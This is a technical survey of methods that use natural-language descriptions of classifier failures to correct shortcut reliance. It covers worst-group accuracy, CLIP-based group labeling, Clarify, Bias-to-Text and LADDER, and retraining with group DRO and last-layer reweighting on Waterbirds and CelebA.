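# Correcting spurious reliance from natural-language descriptions of model failures

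## Shortcuts, group accuracy and failure descriptions

A classifier is a model that assigns labels to inputs after training on labeled examples. Many classifiers come to depend on a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. For example, a model meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds can score well by recognizing the water or trees behind them. The bird's shape and plumage are core features, which determine the correct label even when the data change. People who inspect the model's errors can often describe the problem in a few words, such as "wrong on seabirds in front of trees", and researchers have developed several ways to correct a model from that kind of description.

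*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many failures of this type. Some image classifiers recognized cows on grass but missed them on beaches. Another model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

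They also trained a network to tell stars from moons in a toy dataset where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images of the same kind easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape. An ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same source as the training data, contains the same shortcut and so cannot expose it. The training images also don't show that shape is the intended feature, since position fits the labels equally well. That information has to come from outside the data, for example from a sentence written by someone who knows the task.

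### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a data set holds 1,000 bird photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, with most birds in their usual surroundings. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a shortcut value (here, the background), so there are four groups. The table compares a model that uses only the background with a model that uses only the bird and classifies 92% of each group correctly.

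| Group | Images | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Average accuracy | | 95% | 92% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 92% |

Anyone choosing between the two by average accuracy would take the background model. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For a model $f$ and groups $g$ with test examples $D_g$,

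$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y],$$

where the indicator equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The number of groups multiplies with each further shortcut. Two labels, two backgrounds and two kinds of accompanying object already make eight.

Standard training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $N$ training examples. With $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$, the problem is

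$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_N(\theta)}{N}.$$

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). In the bird example, only 50 of the 1,000 terms in the sum come from birds in unusual surroundings, so mistakes on them add little to the average.

### Why standard training learns the shortcut

The small weight of the rare groups cannot be the whole explanation. The background matches the label in 95% of the photographs, while the bird matches it in all of them, so a model that identified the bird perfectly could reach zero loss without using the background.

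Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied this situation in a linear model. Each input had 300 coordinates. One equaled the label, one was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times larger, and the rest were noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It classified about 90% of examples correctly when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it did not.

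The model relies on the shortcut because gradient training, among the many solutions with zero training error, moves toward the max-margin one. This is the solution with the smallest weights that still puts every training example a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. The shortcut coordinate is large, so even a small weight on it has a large effect on the output. The shortcut misclassifies about 100 of the 1,000 examples, and the model fits those through their noise coordinates, effectively memorizing them. Puli and colleagues therefore blame the training objective more than the data. They designed losses that push all examples toward the same margin, which reduced shortcut reliance on several image and text tasks without anyone labeling the shortcut in the training data. Shortcut reliance can thus be reduced without a description, though such a loss cannot target one particular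 failure.

How easily a network can extract a feature also affects how much the network relies on it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on images of a circle and a square, where each shape's color predicted the label. When both colors were equally predictive, the network relied more on the color of the larger shape. If the size difference was large enough, it did so even when that color was less predictive. Networks may rely on the background rather than the bird because the background usually covers more pixels.

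Networks also learn available features first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The label depends on whether two coordinates differ, while the shortcut is a third coordinate. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, learns the shortcut exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the majority examples by a wide margin, they contribute little further gradient, and learning of the two-coordinate rule stalls. As the number of dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also shows the shortcut being learned before the core feature, using a different simplified model of early training.

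The proof covers only the case in which the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero. When that share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core rule too, while keeping the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. Retraining the last layer or suppressing the shortcut may be enough to correct a network that has already learned the core rule, but a network that hasn't must learn it from examples.

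### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most results on correcting shortcuts come from two image data sets, in the versions introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset made by pasting birds cut from one photograph collection onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which gives steadier estimates for the rare groups, but real projects seldom have such a balanced set to tune on.

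The task in CelebA is to classify whether the celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The shortcut is gender, because few of the blond people are men. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. This correlation was not added artificially, so CelebA is closer to what a practitioner would meet.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and another on CelebA until each reached at least 99.9% training accuracy even in its worst group. On test images, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%, a gap that training accuracy would not have shown even if broken down by group.

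Baseline worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the training settings. Standard training on Waterbirds gave 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% when training stopped after one pass through the data, while average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3%. A correction that "raises worst-group accuracy by 50 points" may owe much of that gain to a weak baseline, so gains are comparable only between methods that start from the same baseline. The data also have defects. Recent work still relies on both sets, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. In a group of 56 images, each wrong label is almost 2% of the group.

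### Comparing images with words

To use a sentence about images, a correction method must determine which images the sentence fits. The usual tool is CLIP, a vision-language model, which relates images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. In each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ wrong pairings. The vectors for an image and a text that fits it therefore end up pointing in similar directions in a shared space.

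The measure is cosine similarity. For an image $I$ with vector $e_I$ and a text $T$ with vector $e_T$,

$$\text{sim}(I,T) = \frac{e_I \cdot e_T}{\|e_I\| \, \|e_T\|}.$$

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors. In two dimensions, an image at (3, 4) has similarity 24/25, or 0.96, with the word "forest" at (4, 3), and similarity 0 with the word "lake" at (4, −3). Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation is the same. A method can score every training image against "forest" and treat images that score above some threshold as showing a forest.

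CLIP also relies on shortcuts. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models. They used each model directly as a classifier, assigning an image to the class whose text was most similar. Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (rank correlation 0.48), but size and worst-group accuracy were almost unrelated on UrbanCars (0.05), a set of car images with two shortcuts. When models differed only in the size of the image network, the larger version's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, although it rose about as often as it fell. Data quality was a better predictor than size. A correction that uses CLIP to find the shortcut can therefore inherit CLIP's own mistakes, and switching to a larger model does not reliably prevent this.

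### Failure descriptions

A failure description is a word, phrase or sentence that identifies which inputs a model gets wrong or what the model wrongly relies on. Users with no training in machine learning can write one. In *Clarify*, a system for correcting image classifiers, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) showed users images that a model had classified correctly and incorrectly and asked them to complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have … in it." Developers can write descriptions as rules. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) give the example "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", for a model that misreads the slang.

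Models can also write the failure descriptions. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) runs a captioning model on misclassified images and extracts the words that recur in the captions. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model propose suspicious patterns, each with a description in words and a short piece of code that checks whether a text has the pattern.

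Descriptions are attractive because they save labor. Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group, requires a group label for every training image, which for CelebA means 162,770 shortcut labels on top of the class labels. With a description, a person writes "men" once and CLIP applies it to every image. Users of Clarify needed 2.7 minutes per data set on average, while Lee and colleagues cite measurements of 4.4 and 10.2 minutes for labeling 100 handwritten characters. At the faster rate, labeling Waterbirds would take about three and a half hours and CelebA about 120. The comparison is rough because judging a background is a different task from reading a character, and the users also had a labeled validation set already sorted into right and wrong predictions. Descriptions save less labor where a few labeled examples would fix the problem anyway. Murty and colleagues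 found that matching between one and seven written rules took up to 100 labeled examples.

A failure description can state where a model fails or what it relies on. For example, a model that should separate squares from ovals might use color instead, because most squares in its training data were blue. "Wrong on red squares" describes where this model fails, while "uses color instead of shape" describes what it relies on. The keywords that Kim and colleagues extract describe where a model fails. For blond hair in CelebA, the keyword is "man", although they note that the classifier associates blond hair with "woman".

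Inferring the cause of a model's failures from the failures themselves can go wrong. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a set of failing images may share one misleading cue or several, or may lack the evidence needed for the task. If a model fails on red squares but not blue ones, colour may not be the cause, since the red squares might also be smaller or blurrier.

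A pattern can correlate with a label in the training data without the model relying on it. In MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a model trained on MNLI may not use the word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for reliance by editing suspected patterns out of the text and checking whether predictions changed. Of ten patterns, the language model BERT relied on nine and the similar model RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. On sentiment data, they found no pattern that the model relied on, and correcting for the correlated patterns anyway did not help.

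The distinction matters more for some corrections than for others. Reweighting the training data only requires separating red squares from the other examples, whatever the reason for the errors, but editing the input requires knowing the feature itself and the values it can take. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) assumes both are known before its method starts.

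### Where a description can act

A description can enter at six points between the training data and the final prediction.

- Data weights: examples that the description picks out count for more during training, so that the model can no longer afford to get them wrong.
- New data: a generator makes examples that break the link between shortcut and label. ALIA, an earlier method outlined in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), uses a language model's summaries of image captions as prompts for new training images.
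- Representations: an edit to the model's internal vectors removes the direction that corresponds to the described feature.
- Attention: an extra term in the training loss penalizes the model for using the image regions or words that the description identifies as irrelevant.
- Training prompts: an added instruction asks a language model to use the shortcut during training, so that it does not learn to do so unasked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests this on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high rating.
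- Predictions: a written rule overrides the output on inputs that meet its condition, or the system averages the outputs over edited copies of the input with different shortcut values. Neither requires retraining for each new description.

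## Turning a description into group labels

Turning a phrase such as "forest" into group labels requires checking whether the phrase fits each image. The answer and the image's class label together define its group. Methods differ mainly in who or what finds the phrase and in how they determine whether an image matches it.

### Descriptions written by users

In Clarify, a person finds the phrase by looking at validation images. The interface shows images from one true class at a time, with correctly classified images on the left and errors on the right. The user only has to spot a difference between the two sides to fill in the blank in Clarify's sentence. In the squares-and-ovals example, the squares on the right are red, so the user types "red".

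Clarify then computes the CLIP similarity between "red" and each validation image, and separates the images above a threshold from the rest. It also displays an error score, which measures how well the phrase separates errors from correct predictions. The program looks for the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, meaning the average of two rates: the share of errors that match the phrase and the share of correct predictions that don't. The score is

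$$\text{error score} = 2 \times (\text{balanced accuracy} - 0.5).$$

Suppose "red" matches 80% of the misclassified squares and 10% of the correctly classified ones. Balanced accuracy is then (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85, and the error score is 0.7. A phrase that matches both groups equally often scores 0, and one that matches every misclassified square and no correctly classified one scores 1.

The display helps the user tell which of two causes explains a low score. If red squares appear among the non-matching images, CLIP has failed to match the word to them, and the user can try "red square" or "crimson" instead. If CLIP has matched the red squares correctly and the score is still low, color doesn't explain the errors, and the user should look for another difference, such as size.

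The final annotation consists of a class $c$, a phrase $T$ and a threshold $\tau$. The user can choose the threshold after inspecting some images or accept the one that maximizes the error score. Clarify then divides the training images of that class into

$$D_{>} = \{x_i : y_i = c,\ \text{sim}(x_i, T) > \tau\} \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\le} = \{x_i : y_i = c,\ \text{sim}(x_i, T) \le \tau\}.$$

Lee and colleagues tested the interface with 26 people recruited online, who had some programming experience but were not required to know any machine learning. Each worked on the class with the most errors in Waterbirds and in CelebA. Their times averaged 2.7 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. On Waterbirds, "forest" and "trees" were common among the users' highest-scoring phrases. On CelebA, about half of the highest-scoring phrases were "men" or "males".

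Other phrases weren't very useful. "Bird" and "hair" fit nearly every image in their data sets, so they can't divide a class, and "been generated by ai" is hard for CLIP to check. Some users gave feedback as general as "the model is wrong", and some noticed only very obvious differences, such as a large object. One participant tried to keep phrases short but sometimes had to combine several criteria, such as dark backgrounds and many trees, to get a good score.

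Users also found failures that the researchers hadn't known about. The models often misclassified people with "dirty blonde" or "bleach blond" hair. These phrases describe where the models fail, but they don't name a shortcut, because hair color is what the models are supposed to predict.

The error score is only a rough guide to which phrase will help. For some CelebA users, "smiles" or "white backgrounds" gave the best worst-group accuracy after retraining, although another of their phrases had a higher error score.

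### Keywords from captions

Bias-to-Text, Kim and colleagues' keyword method, extracts up to 20 words or short phrases for each class from the captions of misclassified validation images. It does not require a user to look at the images. Captioning CelebA's 19,867 validation images took about half an hour on one graphics card, and the remaining steps took less than a minute.

Some frequent words are uninformative. "Species" appears in captions of waterbirds whether or not the classifier got them right. The method therefore gives each keyword $a$ a CLIP score,

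$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $\text{sim}(a, D)$ is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the images in $D$. A positive score means that the keyword fits the errors better than the correct predictions. The published scores appear to be 100 times the value in the formula, so a score of 1 would be a difference of 0.01 in average similarity.

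| Class | Keyword | CLIP score | Accuracy on images with the keyword | Accuracy on the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond (CelebA) | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond (CelebA) | player | 0.42 | 27.8% | 86.0% |
| Blond (CelebA) | face | 0.06 | 88.5% | 86.0% |
| Horizontal bar (ImageNet) | swings | 7.01 | 6.3% | 70.8% |
| Ant (ImageNet) | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% | 30.0% |

Kim and colleagues keep keywords with scores above 1.0. This cutoff drops "player", even though the classifier does worse on images with that keyword than on images with "man". The score averages over all errors in the class, so a keyword that fits only a few of them scores low, however badly the classifier does on images with that keyword.

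For the waterbird class, Kim and colleagues also compared the scores with a measure of subgroup accuracy. They ranked the images by similarity to a keyword and computed the AUROC, the probability that a correctly classified image is more similar to the keyword than a misclassified one. A value of 0.5 means no relationship. "Bamboo", with a CLIP score of 2.85, had an AUROC of 0.29, while "bird" was close to 0.5. Across keywords, the correlation between CLIP score and AUROC was −0.95. Some agreement is expected because both measures use the same CLIP similarities and the same classification errors. The correlation supports using the score to rank keywords, but it is not independent evidence that the classifier relies on bamboo.

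The method labels images by putting the keywords into prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the forest" and assigning each image to the group with the nearest prompt. On Waterbirds, the two groups were land and water backgrounds. On CelebA, the method compared prompts containing "man" or "male" with prompts that left the word out. This approach needs no threshold, but someone has to supply the alternative prompt, for instance by knowing that the other backgrounds are water. The method identified blond men and waterbirds on land almost perfectly when checked against the true labels, and did better than three earlier methods for discovering failures.

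On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, keywords were less reliable. Lee and colleagues compared them with phrases they had written in Clarify for 31 classes. For bighorn sheep they had written "rocky hillside", while the top keyword was "goat", which nearly describes the animal itself. Another keyword, "baby shower", applied to only three of the 50 bakery images. Their phrase was never the top keyword and was among the top ten in only five classes. The classifier averaged 21.1% accuracy on the harder images picked out by their phrases, compared with 45.2% on those picked out by the top keywords.

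This comparison favors Clarify because the researchers chose classes where they had found failures with it. They had first used caption keywords to find promising classes, so the two approaches can work together. On ImageNet-V2, a separately collected test set, the classifier still did worse on the described images in 25 of the 31 classes. The other six descriptions may have fit accidents of the validation set, which has only 50 images per class.

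### Attributes proposed by a language model

Single keywords leave out much of what a caption or medical report contains. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read whole sentences and propose attributes the classifier may depend on.

The sentences come from a search based on the classifier's internal features. LADDER first learns a linear map from these features to the image vectors of a vision-language model. For one class, it then subtracts the average mapped vector of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones:

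$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}.$$

It scores each sentence by the dot product of its vector with $\Delta$ and keeps the top 200 for photographs or the top 100 for medical images. For photographs, the sentences are automatic captions. For chest X-rays, they come from radiology reports in a different collection, so the X-rays being tested don't need their own reports.

The calculation is close to the Bias-to-Text score with the sign reversed, because averaging a keyword's dot products with many images gives the same result as taking its dot product with the average of those images. With the sign reversed, LADDER looks for things that are present in the correctly classified images and missing from the misclassified ones. This is useful when the images the model gets wrong have something missing. Some Clarify users wrote "no water", but CLIP often handles negation poorly,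 so it is easier to search for "water" and take the images that don't match.

GPT-4o, the language model in the main experiments, receives the sentences and the name of the task but no images. The prompt leaves out words such as "water" and "tube" that would reveal the answer. The model returns a list of attributes and five test sentences for each. For birds in flight, one test sentence describes a bird soaring high in the sky. LADDER averages the five sentence vectors, which makes the result less sensitive to the wording of any one sentence, and measures each image's similarity to the average. If the images with low similarity have an error rate at least 10% above the whole class's rate, LADDER treats them as a systematic failure.

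To assign group labels, LADDER converts the similarity into a probability and marks the attribute as present if the probability exceeds 0.5. It labels a held-out validation set rather than the full training set, which is enough because it retrains only the classifier's last layer.

The clearest example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labeled as pneumothorax show a tube. The retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and the language model proposed their presence as an attribute. Among patients with pneumothorax, the classifier was right for about 98% of those with tubes and 31% of those without. A diagnosis matters most for patients who have not yet been treated, and these patients have no tube.

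The language model's other proposals for this classifier included the size of the pneumothorax and whether it was loculated, meaning confined to a pocket. Those are properties of the disease, and teaching the classifier to ignore them could do harm. On mammograms, Ghosh and colleagues treat calcifications as a shortcut for cancer, although some kinds of calcification are a warning sign of it. A gap in accuracy doesn't show which attributes are shortcuts, so Ghosh and colleagues have clinicians review the proposals before any correction.

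### Errors in the labels

Even a good description can produce poor groups if the matching is inaccurate, and this affects rare groups most. In the Waterbirds training set, about 1,060 waterbirds are on water and 56 are on land. A labeler that is right 95% of the time on both backgrounds would find 53 of the 56 land images, but it would also put 53 water images in the same group, so half of that group would be wrong. Raising the matching threshold removes some of the false matches but also some of the real ones.

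A fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. With the usual logistic conversion, LADDER's cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to a similarity of zero. Ordinary CLIP similarities are mostly above zero even for texts that don't fit the image, so the same cutoff applied to them would mark almost every image as a match. Clarify avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each phrase, but it chooses the threshold that best predicts the model's errors, which may not be the one that best identifies, say, forests.

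CLIP may also mix the described feature with others. *HIBUG2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) attributes incoherent groups in earlier work to this kind of mixing, citing automatic descriptions such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Its system instead has a multimodal GPT model fill in a fixed list of attributes for each image, covering the main object, the background and overall properties such as sharpness. The model can also answer "not visible". Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change a group's average accuracy. That is reasonable for finding failures in large groups, but the Waterbirds example shows how the same error rate can ruin a small group.

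Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, put off the yes-or-no decision. They study object detectors, where one image can contain both correct and incorrect detections. A vision-language model receives a description, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, together with the location of an object, and answers whether the description fits. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers, the match is

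$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

The method keeps a description only if errors become more frequent as $c$ rises, a pattern that random false matches should not produce. The default test uses the steepest slope in any group of neighboring matches. A group can contain as few as five objects, so a steep slope could arise by chance. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that requires a statistically significant rank correlation.

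The method was tested on failures that human annotators had matched to expert descriptions. On average, 73% of the ten best matches in a discovered group belonged to the true group, compared with 63% for the strongest competing method. Group-based training would still need a cutoff on $c$, but the trend test can screen out bad descriptions first.

### Failures that are hard to describe

Models trained on everyday photographs often lack the vocabulary for specialist images. When Kim and colleagues ran their captioning model on chest X-rays, it produced captions such as "broken nose". For aerial photographs, it produced captions like "city from the air", which are true of nearly every image in the set. For medical images, Ghosh and colleagues use vision-language models trained on X-rays or mammograms. They also tried replacing radiology reports with text generated from the X-rays, but real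 reports gave better results.

Sometimes the relevant information is in metadata rather than the image. Given a table of patient and scanner data for mammograms, LADDER's language model proposed age as an attribute, and the classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. The group labels can then come from the table, without image matching.

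A description can also be inaccurate and still point to a real problem. In household photographs from around the world, Bias-to-Text returned "cave" for misclassified wardrobes. The wardrobes were in dark rooms in low-income homes, which the captioning model described as caves. The word separates these images from the others, but a reader would need to look at the photographs to understand the failure. Bias-to-Text also returned "bee" for images labeled "fly" because the pictures showed bees and the labels were wrong. Giving those images more weight in training would reinforce the labeling error.

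Other failures depend on a relationship between features or a combination of them. Ghosh and colleagues built a bird data set in which most training images of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box. The language model correctly proposed the boxes' relative position as the shortcut after receiving detailed captions. A list of objects could not capture this shortcut because both boxes appear in every image. Labeling images is harder than describing the failure in these cases, because CLIP-type models often give similar scores to "yellow left of red" and "red left of yellow".

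Chen and colleagues searched for combinations of three attributes on which a bear classifier made errors. They found, for instance, that it confused white teddy bears with polar bears when the toy wasn't holding anything. They reported 1,086 such error groups for a single ResNet-18, too many to review by hand. The search kept groups with as few as ten images, so some could have low accuracy by chance.

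Clarify can correct only failures that its users can describe briefly. Lee and colleagues note that this excludes failures that only a specialist would recognize and those that people can see but cannot easily describe.

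## Retraining with group labels inferred from descriptions

After using a description to sort the images into groups, a developer can retrain the classifier with algorithms designed for hand-labeled groups. Group DRO and last-layer retraining are both widely used. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. Last-layer retraining fits a new output layer to data with equal-sized groups and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

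### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Group DRO is short for group distributionally robust optimization, and Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in their 2019 paper. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) state its objective in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*. For a finite training set it is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \ell(f_\theta(x), y),$$

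where $D_g$ holds the training examples of group $g$. In the set of 1,000 bird photographs, the 25 waterbirds on land supply 2.5% of the terms in the standard loss. Under group DRO, they supply all of them for as long as they are the worst group.

In practice the algorithm moves between groups gradually. It gives each group a weight $q_g$ and, after each step, increases the weights of groups with high loss:

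$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h \, e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. With $\eta = 1$, two groups that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.0 would have weights of 0.29 and 0.71 after one step. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of update in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*. They point out that training only on the worst group can be inefficient when several groups have high error rates.

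Giving a group extra weight has little effect if the network can fit every training example. Standard training on Waterbirds and CelebA fit nearly all of them, even in the worst groups, which left almost no loss to reweight. Qiao and colleagues note that a large network trained on a weighted loss is likely to reach the same solution as standard training. Group DRO therefore needs regularization, such as a strong penalty on large network parameters or early stopping, to keep the network from memorizing the rare groups.

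Clarify uses a simpler version with two subsets of one class, the images that match the user's phrase ($D_>$) and those that don't ($D_\le$). The loss is

$$\max\left( L(D_>),\ L(D_\le) \right).$$

The program takes the maximum separately for each batch of images. If the red squares in a batch have an average loss of 1.1 and the other squares 0.2, that step trains on the red squares. Lee and colleagues train only a final linear layer on a frozen CLIP network. Their formula leaves out the other classes, and on its own it would give a low loss to a classifier that labels everything a square, so training must also include ovals. They also tried weighting the two subsets equally instead of taking the maximum.

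### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), starts from a network that has already gone through standard training. As Qiao and colleagues describe it, the developer freezes every layer except the last and retrains that layer on separate data with equal numbers from each group. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector that the frozen layers produce for input $x$, $B$ the balanced set and $W$ the weights of the last layer. Retraining then solves

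$$\min_{W} \; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \ell(W\phi(x), y) + \lambda R(W),$$

where $R$ penalizes large weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Balancing can leave most of the data unused. If the separate data had the same proportions as the 1,000 bird photographs, the balanced set would contain 25 images from each of the four groups, and the other 900 would go unused. The developer can instead repeat images from the rare groups. In earlier results that Lee and colleagues cite, repeating images gave lower worst-group accuracy than discarding images from the larger groups on Waterbirds (51.3% against 63.9%), but higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (89.6% against 76.9%).

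DFR relies on the frozen layers having learned the core feature. Qiao and colleagues cite evidence that standard training usually learns features that suit all groups, and that retraining the last layer can undo much of the reliance on the shortcut. The last layer also has few parameters, so it can't easily memorize exceptions.

LADDER applies this procedure once for each hypothesis $H$, meaning each attribute that its language model proposed. For "ocean", it builds a balanced set from validation images using the inferred ocean labels and fits a separate output layer. To classify a new image $x$, it measures the image's similarity $s_H(x)$ to the test sentences for every hypothesis and uses the output layer of the best match,

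$$H^* = \arg\max_{H} \; s_H(x).$$

An image of a bird at sea therefore goes to the layer trained to ignore the sea. The rule is less suited to the failures LADDER targets, which occur when an attribute is missing. A chest X-ray without a tube should have low similarity to "chest tube", so a layer trained for some other attribute may classify it. The rule also compares scores for different sentences, and some sentences may score higher on almost every image.

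### Accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for a linear layer on a CLIP ResNet-50. "Average user" and "best user" refer to the 26 people recruited online.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Standard, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
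| Clarify, average user | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| DFR, true group labels | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO, true group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On Waterbirds, retraining with the average user's description raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered average accuracy by 11.9. That is worthwhile only if errors on the rare group are especially harmful. The best user's description matched the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with true group labels and lowered average accuracy by only 5.3 points. Worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.0 points across users, more than the average gain, so some users' descriptions probably reduced it.

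These averages may also overstate how well the users did. Lee and colleagues retrained a model on every phrase and reported the best-performing one from each user. In their list of phrases, they mark the one with the highest worst-group accuracy for each person, without stating there whether they used validation or test images to choose it. An appendix gives a different rule: only the phrase with the highest error score is used for retraining. Someone correcting a real model could follow the error-score rule, but choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. If they chose using test images, the 69.8% also partly reflects luck from picking the best of several attempts.

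The description seems to help much more on CelebA, but balancing the classes achieves a good part of the gain without one. Only about 15% of the training images show blond people, and giving the two hair-color classes equal weight raised worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8%. The average user's description added another 18 points. On Waterbirds, class balancing lowered worst-group accuracy.

On Waterbirds, a stronger network leaves less for a description to correct. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, standard training already reached 79.5% worst-group accuracy. A description written by one of the researchers raised this to 81.8%, while group DRO with true group labels reached 88.5%.

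Kim and colleagues retrained a whole ResNet-50 with group DRO, using the group labels inferred with Bias-to-Text. Compared with standard training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.1%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, and average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%. Group DRO with true labels had slightly lower worst-group accuracy than with inferred labels, at 89.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA.

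Kim and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the true labels may explain this difference, but chance and tuning could explain it just as well. The true-label results have spreads of 1.3 and 1.5 points and come from an earlier paper, while Kim and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings for their own model. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which normally requires someone to label the groups in those images, so the method saves less labeling than it appears to.

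The correction also depends on how many exceptions the data contains. Kim and colleagues varied the share of exceptions in a version of MetaShift, a data set where cats mostly appear indoors and dogs outdoors, so the exceptions are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. With 12% exceptions, retraining with inferred labels raised worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 74.5%, compared with 77.8% for true labels. With 1%, inferred labels raised it from 37.5% to 51.6% and true labels reached only 52.6%, so better labels would hardly have helped with so few exceptions.

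When Kim and colleagues added the useless keyword "face" to "man" on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.4% to 90.0%. They argue that a meaningless keyword selects a random subset, which group DRO would treat like any other data. Because they kept the useful keyword, "man", their test doesn't establish how much of the gain would remain with "face" alone.

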